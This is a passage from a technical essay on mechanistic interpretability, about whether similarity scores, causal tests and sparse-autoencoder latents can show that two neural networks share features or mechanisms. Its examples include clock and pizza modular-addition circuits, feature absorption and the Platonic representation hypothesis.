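The main objection to the causal view is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Some networks had ordinary attention and others had constant attention. Both kinds learned to place the numbers around a circle, with the number $a$ at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/59$. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks then used the circle in different ways.

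In the *clock* algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in networks with ordinary attention, the network adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention makes possible. The score that it gives to a possible answer $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

In the *pizza* algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the algebra. The average is

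$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

so it lies inside the circle, on a line whose angle is half the angle of the sum. On a 12-hour dial, all the pairs that add up to 4, such as 1 and 3 or 7 and 9, have midpoints on the line from 2 to 8. Later units double the angle, and the final score is

$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

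The extra factor is a weakness. On the 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although one adds up to 8 and the other to 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of $w$, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

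Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by their scores. In the network with constant attention, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on $a - b$. When they isolated a single circle in this network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

A causal test based only on final answers would miss this difference, since both kinds of network get the sums right. A defender of the causal view can reply that such a test is too crude. In an *interchange intervention*, researchers copy an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. In a clock network, copying the internal sum from a run on 5 and 6 should have the same effect as copying it from a run on 4 and 7, because only the total matters. In a pizza network, the two copies would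 lead to the same answer but with different scores, because 5 and 6 are closer together than 4 and 7.

This reply makes the causal view more discriminating, but it also makes the result depend on more choices. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that to score such interventions, researchers need a proposed algorithm and a mapping from its steps to parts of the network, and that they often search for the mapping that fits best. Sun and Toneva point out that the mapping has to be restricted. If researchers allow any mapping, then under mild assumptions the fit is no longer evidence of how the network computes its answer.

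Later work also casts doubt on the example. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks use two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and several circles together leave one clear answer. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks without attention.

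Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock algorithm, as originally described, doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to the units after attention. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two kinds of attention gave almost indistinguishable results. A network that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus (a doughnut shape), but the disc is a linear projection of that torus.

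There is good evidence that the two kinds of network share their early geometry, so clock and pizza are a weaker counterexample than they seemed in 2023. But the two published networks still differ in how their scores depend on $a - b$. Whether that makes them different mechanisms depends on how finely one describes a mechanism. Judging by causal effect alone doesn't settle this, because one must first decide whether to compare final answers, scores or internal steps.

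### Several circuits for one task

The same problem arises within a single language model. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt by finding which earlier components made each attention head attend where it did. The circuits fell into two groups in GPT-2, according to the order of the names, and into smaller groups in Pythia-160M, according to wording such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

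Both groups of GPT-2 circuits use head 9 of layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, but the head receives very different signals in each group. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, this mark would be useless, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. Still, ablating the head would presumably harm performance on both kinds of prompt, and that effect alone wouldn't show that the head finds the name in two different ways.

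In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how well a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They changed the wording, subject matter or complexity of four tasks and found a circuit for each version. They then ablated everything outside the circuit to see how much of the model's performance it preserved. Of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on each other's version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The 86 pairs are hard to interpret because one mechanism might include the other or the two might only overlap.

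The same study found that a circuit can pass a causal test while combining two mechanisms. A circuit for arithmetic preserved none of Llama-3.1-8B's performance on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for boxes preserved only 12% of its performance on arithmetic. But when Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using an equal mix of the two tasks, they found one that preserved 92% on arithmetic and 70% on boxes. Almost all of this circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the high scores could easily have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

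In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2, then searched for another while penalising any overlap with the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Each chose the right name every time when all other connections were switched off. If sufficiency is the test, the two circuits are equally good candidates for a match in another model.

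It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses two separate mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues switched off only the first circuit, the model chose the right name just 46% of the time, even though about 93% of the second circuit's connections remained. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are very important, or the rest of the model interferes with what remains of the second circuit. Either way, a part's effect depends on what else is running. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that GPT-2 has backup heads, which are mostly idle until researchers ablate the main heads for this task. The backup heads then take over, so ablation can make an important head look unimportant.

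Causal tests are also good at showing when circuits that look different do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a repeated sequence. Some sequences contained rare tokens and others common ones, and the circuits differed accordingly. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits preserved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal states between rare and common sequences also worked. A researcher who compared only the circuits' connections might instead have concluded that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

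Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests distinguished the two rules. However, the tests compare connections between whole components, so they could miss a difference in the signals that a single head receives. Franco and colleagues found a difference of this kind in GPT-2.

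## The case that single features have no exact counterparts

Similarity scores, combined criteria and causal tests are all ways of choosing a feature's counterpart. They assume that one exists, which requires both networks, or both dictionaries, to consist of the same features. The most sceptical view is that the two often consist of different features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both dictionaries can describe the same activations, but no latent in one has an exact counterpart in the other. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, since a blue square then needs one active latent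 instead of two. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the "blue square" direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them, so it would count as a match for either under a cutoff of 0.7.

### Splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* happens when one dictionary has several narrow latents where another has a single broad one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A different dictionary might have one latent for both. Chanin and colleagues consider such splits fairly harmless because a researcher can easily recognise the two halves, but neither half is an exact counterpart of the single latent.

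*Absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" by two perpendicular unit vectors, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and the activation vector for "short" is $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$. An SAE could use one latent for each direction, with activations that add up to 2. Or it could give the "short" latent the direction $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})/\sqrt{2}$ and an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on this word. Both solutions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the one with absorption has a lower sparsity penalty. The SAE then has a latent that seems to detect an initial S but doesn't activate on "short".

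Chanin and colleagues observed this absorption with four artificial features. The SAE learned one latent for each feature when the features occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the second, more general feature.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for an initial S did not activate on "short" and a latent for the word "short" activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for an initial S, but its activation was large enough to compensate. Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when they first removed the S component from the latent's direction. They tested hundreds of SAEs on language models and found absorption in all of them.

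Absorption can make the choice of similarity score affect which latents match. If one SAE absorbs $\mathbf{a}$ and another doesn't, the two SAEs' "starts with S" latents have a decoder cosine of 1 but different activations. Their "short" latents are active on exactly the same words but have a decoder cosine of only 0.71.

### Dictionaries that differ only in seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents recur when only the SAE's starting weights change. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then matched latents one-to-one between the SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. Only 42% of the latents had the same partner in both matchings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For SAEs with about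 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

After seven more SAEs were trained on the Pythia model, an average of about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These latents were usually harder to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its matched partner responded to fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10.

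The results hardly changed when Paulo and Belrose instead matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, so a better matching rule would not have helped much. The type of SAE made more difference. SAEs that penalise large activations agreed better across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents on each input and set the rest to zero. Longer training increased agreement, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

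Some of the instability may come from the text used to train the SAEs. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that SAEs learn arbitrary latents from text the model can't handle well. When they trained SAEs for Pythia 2.8B on text the model had generated, two SAEs with different seeds shared 29% of their latents, compared with 13% to 22% when the text was collections of instructions and answers. However, ordinary web text gave about as much agreement as model-generated text, and often slightly more. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share was only 9% to 11% with either web or model-generated text, so unsuitable text can't be the whole explanation.

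### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would give every feature its own latent, using eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction. A latent that improved it carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Latents with no cosine similarity above 0.7 to any latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. In the step from 768 to 1,536 latents, this was true of 657 of the larger SAE's latents, including one for the phrase "make sure".

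They also trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activations. It had 2,304 latents and described each direction with about four of them. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with "E". Its latents resembled those of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which suggests that some latents in large SAEs are combinations of latents in small ones.

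The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something its parts do not. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they are unsure whether such a list exists.

### Subspaces that recur

When a latent does not reappear in a new dictionary, that dictionary may have lost what the latent represented, or may represent it with other directions. Suppose one SAE learns the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another learns $\tfrac13(2,2,-1)$, $\tfrac13(2,-1,2)$ and $\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but any direction from one has a cosine of either 0.67 or −0.33 with any direction from the other, so no latent has a match at a cutoff of 0.7.

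Gerasimov and colleagues compared their 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had such a latent, and unstable if at most 5% did. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Training on more text reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

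Stable latents were more often about phrases and meanings, such as "no longer", reflexive pronouns, or words related to peace and calm. Unstable latents were more often about fragments of words, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. Given only short descriptions of the latents, GPT-5 told the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy. Removing unstable latents also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often.

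To test whether the unstable latents shared a subspace, they took the directions of these latents in one SAE and found the $r$ dimensions that captured most of their variation. They then measured how well the same dimensions captured the unstable latents of another SAE. If $P$ is the projection onto the $r$ dimensions and the columns of $X$ are the second SAE's unstable directions, the captured share is

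$$\frac{\lVert PX\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

This share was close to what they got by choosing the best $r$ dimensions for the second SAE itself.

The shared region is large, though. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension, the unstable directions fill 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of 480 dimensions would capture 62.5% of any set of directions on average, so the overlap is informative mainly when $r$ is small. In a second, more convincing test, they trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE by their directions, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs.

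Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although they spanned similar subspaces in each run. Since the researchers had put those 20 features there, the example shows that an SAE can fail to isolate features that exist. Unstable latents therefore don't prove that a network lacks single features. The researchers caution that other mechanisms could produce some of the unstable latents in real models.

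### Dividing a latent among several partners

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* measures how much of a latent corresponds to each candidate, rather than choosing a single partner. It uses *optimal transport*, a method for moving weight from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost.

A latent's energy is the average of its squared activation, and its weight is its share of its dictionary's total energy. A *transport plan* is a table whose entry $P_{jk}$ is the amount of weight that goes from latent $j$ in one dictionary to latent $k$ in the other. Each row must add up to the weight of latent $j$, and each column to the weight of latent $k$. Among all such tables, the method looks for the one with the lowest total cost

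$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\cdot 2(1-\rho_{jk})$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the code cosine, the measure of agreement between activations in Li's layer test. An extra term spreads the weight slightly, which ensures that there is only one best plan. Without that term, one-to-one matching is the special case in which the dictionaries are the same size and all latents have equal weight.

Suppose latent A1 is active on all words starting with "L", and another dictionary splits these words between B1 for lower-case words and B2 for capitalised ones. B1 and B2 have the same direction as A1 and are as active as A1 on their own words. If 70% of A1's energy comes from lower-case words and no other latents are involved, the plan must assign 0.7 of A1's weight to B1 and 0.3 to B2. If A1's energy is 10, B1's energy is 7, and the average product of their activations is also 7. The code cosine between A1 and B1 is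 therefore $7/\sqrt{10\times 7}=\sqrt{0.7}$.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of A1's weight** | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Code cosine with A1** | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| **Cost per unit of weight** | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The total cost is 0.50. If we instead matched latents one to one by code cosine with a cutoff of 0.7, we would pair A1 with B1 and conclude that B2 had no counterpart. If A1 were split evenly among three latents, each would have a code cosine of only 0.58 with it, so A1 would have no match.

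The method can also describe absorption. If "short" accounts for 5% of the energy of a "starts with S" latent, then in the idealised case the plan assigns 95% of that latent's weight to the "starts with S" latent in the other dictionary and 5% to the latent that absorbed "short".

A real correspondence between features can be uneven. Two SAEs on a tiny language model trained on children's stories each had a latent whose top words included "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the smaller latent's weight went to the larger one, but this made up only 54.76% of the larger latent's weight. The smaller latent therefore seems to correspond to about half of the larger one.

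A transport plan has to send every latent's weight somewhere, so even a latent with no good match gets partners. The transport cost measures how good those partners are. In larger models, the weakest latents, which together had about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the total cost. The fraction of weight the plan sends from one latent to another also depends on the text used for the comparison, and it doesn't establish that the two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

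### Evidence that real units exist

Much of this evidence concerns SAEs, so the problem may lie with SAEs rather than with the idea of single features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* assumes that a model builds each vector from at most $K$ directions on a fixed list. It proves that if these features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer directions in total would need at least $2K$ active features. The paper calls the features on the original list *atomic*.

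An SAE usually has too few latents to cover the whole list. The theory predicts that it will learn the most common atomic features and that larger SAEs will learn more of them. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agree less across seeds. Their finding is compatible with that prediction, because the share of latents with a match can fall while the number with a match rises.

The paper tests the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, at a cutoff of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The baseline, principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most), matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%.

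The baseline makes it unlikely that the SAEs agreed only because the texts were similar. But it is easy to beat, because principal components depend heavily on the data and there is little reason to expect them to be features. Between 41% and 74% of the SAE directions had no match.

The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Suppose a model has atomic features for pets, dogs and cats. With room for one latent, an SAE learns a general pet latent. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single latent covers all pets. With room for three, it can learn each feature separately.

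Something similar happened with words starting with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent was active on nearly all of the tested words. At 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent was active on only 24% of words starting with "ab" and 39% of those starting with "as". At 131,072 latents, a general latent was again active on at least 93% of words in each group, alongside separate latents for the narrower groups. The drop disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per text as the largest ones, so overly strict sparsity may have caused it.

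These comparisons are all within a single model. When the researchers compared the two embedding models, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents (8%) matched at a correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 matched at 0.5. The models share many features, but most latents in these dictionaries have no close counterpart in the other model.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives another reason not to infer too much from failed matches: *superposition*, the mixing of several features in each unit, which SAEs are meant to undo. A unit that responds to one feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{3}$ (about 0.58) with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two independent ones. Networks can also mix the same features in different ways. Suppose one network has a unit that mixes features 1 and 2 and another that mixes 3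 and 4, while a second network has units that mix 2 and 3 and 4 and 5. The best pairs then have a correlation of only 0.5, even though both networks represent features 2, 3 and 4.

They tested this by training pairs of small networks from different seeds to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. With 16 or 32 units, SAE latents matched much better than the units. With 8 units the score fell, possibly because the two networks had stored different features. In image classifiers, using latents raised the score in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50.

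Linear regression, however, generally predicted one network's latents from the other's less well than it predicted units from units. Longon and colleagues attribute this to errors in the SAEs, and they acknowledge that an SAE might construct new representations instead of uncovering existing ones. Still, poor matches between units are weak evidence that two networks have different features.

### Matching subspaces

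If networks share subspaces rather than single features, pairing the latents inside a subspace is of little use, because their exact directions depend on the random seed. Similarity scores such as SVCCA can still compare whole subspaces, because rotating the axes doesn't change the scores.

It is less clear how large the subspaces should be. McCann's rotations aligned the whole activation spaces of different Pythia models fairly well, but that didn't show which parts corresponded. A smaller subspace would be more informative but might not recur across models. Gerasimov and colleagues treat all the unstable latents as one set, so their results don't show whether that set divides into smaller subspaces that each recur.

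The other kinds of evidence also apply to subspaces. A subspace belongs to a layer, forms at some point in training and affects later parts of the network. Researchers can ablate it by removing the part of each activation vector that lies within it, and the result doesn't depend on which directions they use to describe the subspace. Attention heads, which Trott studied, are less affected by the problem because the architecture fixes their boundaries, although a network can still spread one function over several heads.

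Ordinary matching is still reasonable for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs and built new dictionaries from those that recurred most often. After brief training, these dictionaries lost almost no reconstruction quality. Researchers comparing two networks could train several SAEs on each, look for one-to-one partners among the latents that recur, and compare the rest as groups.

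## Does a high similarity score show a shared mechanism?

The four views differ first on what a high score proves. On the similarity-score view, it is enough to establish that two parts correspond, but on the other three it is at most a clue, because two networks might score highly by chance or resemble each other in ways that have little to do with how they work. Most of the evidence concerns scores for whole layers, such as CKA and RSA, but much of it is also relevant to units and latents.

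### How high a score can be by chance

Two layers can get a high similarity score even if their activations are unrelated. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) attributes this to the width and depth of the networks.

If two layers each have $d$ units whose activations on $n$ inputs are random noise, their expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.11 for layers of 128 units, 0.50 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Any two lists of random numbers correlate slightly by chance, and CKA adds up the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones don't cancel. Wider layers score higher because they contain more pairs of units. The units in a real layer correlate with one another, which lowers these figures, but wider layers still tend to have a higher baseline.

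Scores based on *shared nearest neighbours* largely avoid this problem. In each network, researchers list the $k$ other inputs whose activation vectors are closest to a given input's, then calculate the fraction of neighbours that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour on one list has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being on the other, so the expected score is also $k/(n-1)$. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$ inputs, this is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01, whatever the width.

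Depth matters because researchers rarely know in advance which layers to compare. They usually compute the score for all $M$ pairs of layers and report the highest. If the chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, which raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.23 to 2.78. This is a slow increase, but it favours deep networks, which are usually also wide. The same problem affects latents. When Wang and colleagues looked for the best match to each Pythia latent, they took the maximum over about 590,000 Mamba latents, so their comparison with random SAEs was essential.

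Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with a permutation test. They shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its activations on one photograph are paired with the other network's activations on an unrelated one. This leaves the geometry of each network intact and destroys only the link between them. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute the scores for all the layer pairs, and take the maximum again. After 200 shuffles, they find the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed, and rescale the original score $s$:

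$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if $\tau$ is 0.20, but only 0.20 if $\tau$ is 0.50. On random data, the calibrated scores stayed near zero at every width and depth. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best pair did not work, because the choice raises the score. The test also assumes the inputs are interchangeable. If some belong together, such as frames from one video, the shuffles have to account for those groups.

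### The Platonic hypothesis

Calibration changed the evidence for a bold claim about similarity between networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world that produces the data. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. One of the paper's arguments is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general networks have less room to differ.

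Huh and colleagues' best-known experiment compared vision models with language models. They gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia, gave the language models the captions, and measured the share of each item's 10 nearest neighbours ($k=10$) that the two models had in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it tended to agree with the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which is about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

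Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of models. Before calibration, the CKA between language and vision models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, but the one for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since two networks with the same geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't true.

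### How local is the agreement?

An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 may not be very close to it. If a small collection contains only two cars, the second can be the first one's nearest neighbour in both a vision model and a language model because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

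*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million images and captions. With $k$ still at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When $k$ was instead kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

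You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. For each model, they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The trees overlapped more than chance would predict in all 204 pairs of models, and the overlap generally grew with model size. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the scores dropped sharply. In one very strict setting, where a 1% mismatch in length cut a link's weight by 63%, only about 6% of the original score remained. The trend with model size also flattened as the requirement became stricter, which is better evidence that larger models converge on which inputs are linked more than on the lengths of the links.

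A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these links made up about 88% of the tree links shared between vision and language models, so the tree score mostly repeats a local similarity score.

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration rules out global convergence. Suppose a larger model raises the raw score from 0.60 to 0.65 but also raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60. The calibrated score then falls from 0.20 to 0.125. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum over layers changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared models at a fixed depth, either halfway through or at the last layer, the trend kept its sign after calibration. There is good evidence that models share at least coarse neighbourhoods, but whether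 their global geometry converges is still an open question.

### The same function with a different geometry

Even a score far above chance measures only how similarly two layers arrange their inputs, and the rest of each network may use that arrangement differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* how loosely representation and function can be related in linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly.

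A linear network with one hidden layer turns an input $\mathbf{x}$ into hidden activations $W_1\mathbf{x}$ and then into an output $W_2W_1\mathbf{x}$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$ and change the weights as follows:

$$W_1 \rightarrow QW_1, \qquad W_2 \rightarrow W_2Q^{-1}$$

The hidden activations become $QW_1\mathbf{x}$. The output is $W_2Q^{-1}QW_1\mathbf{x}$, which is the same as before because $Q^{-1}Q$ cancels.

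For example, let both weight matrices in network A be the identity, so that its hidden activations and outputs are equal to its inputs. Network B is the same network after inserting

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On the input $(0,1)$, network A has hidden activations $(0,1)$ and network B has $(2,1)$. B's second layer turns $(2,1)$ back into $(0,1)$, so the outputs are identical. The inputs $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ have the same hidden activations in both networks. These are the distances between the three hidden vectors:

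| Pair of inputs | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| **(1, 0) and (0, 1)** | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| **(1, 0) and (−1, 0)** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **(0, 1) and (−1, 0)** | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The RSA score, which is the rank correlation between the two columns, is exactly 0, and CKA is 0.58. The neighbourhoods also differ, since the nearest neighbour of $(-1,0)$ is $(0,1)$ in A but $(1,0)$ in B. Someone who relied on RSA would conclude that the networks have nothing in common, although they compute the same function on every possible input.

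Conversely, two networks can have perfect similarity scores but compute different functions. Suppose network C has the same first layer as A, but its second layer swaps the two outputs. A and C have identical hidden activations, so every score comparing those activations is perfect, but the networks give different outputs whenever the two inputs differ.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes a seemingly opposite claim, that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. It defines representational similarity by how well one can reconstruct the input. If two layers both preserve the input, one can use either for any task that depends on it. This is true of A, B and C, whose hidden layers all contain the full input. But the guarantee concerns what one could read from a layer, and the second layers of A and C use that information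 differently.

### When geometry and function come back together

Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to noise in the *weights* rules out arbitrary choices of $Q$. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't, because both depend on the combined matrix $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ leaves unchanged.

If small random errors $E_1$ and $E_2$ affect the two weight matrices, the output changes by approximately

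$$E_2W_1\mathbf{x} + W_2E_1\mathbf{x}$$

Large hidden activations amplify the errors in the second layer, and large weights in the second layer amplify the errors in the first. For the small networks above, if the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average squared error is proportional to the sum of all the squared weights. This sum is 4 for A and 12 for B, so the same weight noise causes three times as much average squared error in B.

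The sum is smallest when $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, which leaves all distances between hidden vectors unchanged. More generally, Braun and colleagues proved that all linear networks that solve a task with the least sensitivity to weight noise have the same inner products between hidden activation vectors. If two such networks compute the same function, their CKA and RSA scores will therefore both be 1.

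Even in robust linear networks, identical hidden geometry determines the outputs only up to a rotation or reflection. Network C, for example, is as robust as A and has the same hidden geometry, but its outputs are swapped.

Training may favour robust solutions even without added noise. In earlier work, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) found that $Q$ is close to a rotation or reflection in linear networks trained from small weights. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear ReLU network on handwritten digits, also from small weights, and its hidden geometry reflected the digit classes. But they then adjusted the weights so that the hidden activations on 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the label the network gave any training image. There is no reason to expect ordinary training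 to produce such a network.

### Symmetries in the inputs

But ordinary training can produce networks that do the same thing with different representational geometries. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that this happens when the inputs have a symmetry, such as images that are equally likely to appear at any angle.

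In their simplest example, the input is a direction on a circle and four ReLU units represent it. The units' preferred directions are 90° apart, and a unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. One can turn all four preferred directions by the same angle $\varphi$ and still recover the input perfectly with a suitably adjusted linear readout. But for two inputs 90° apart, the inner product of the activation vectors is

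$$\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$$

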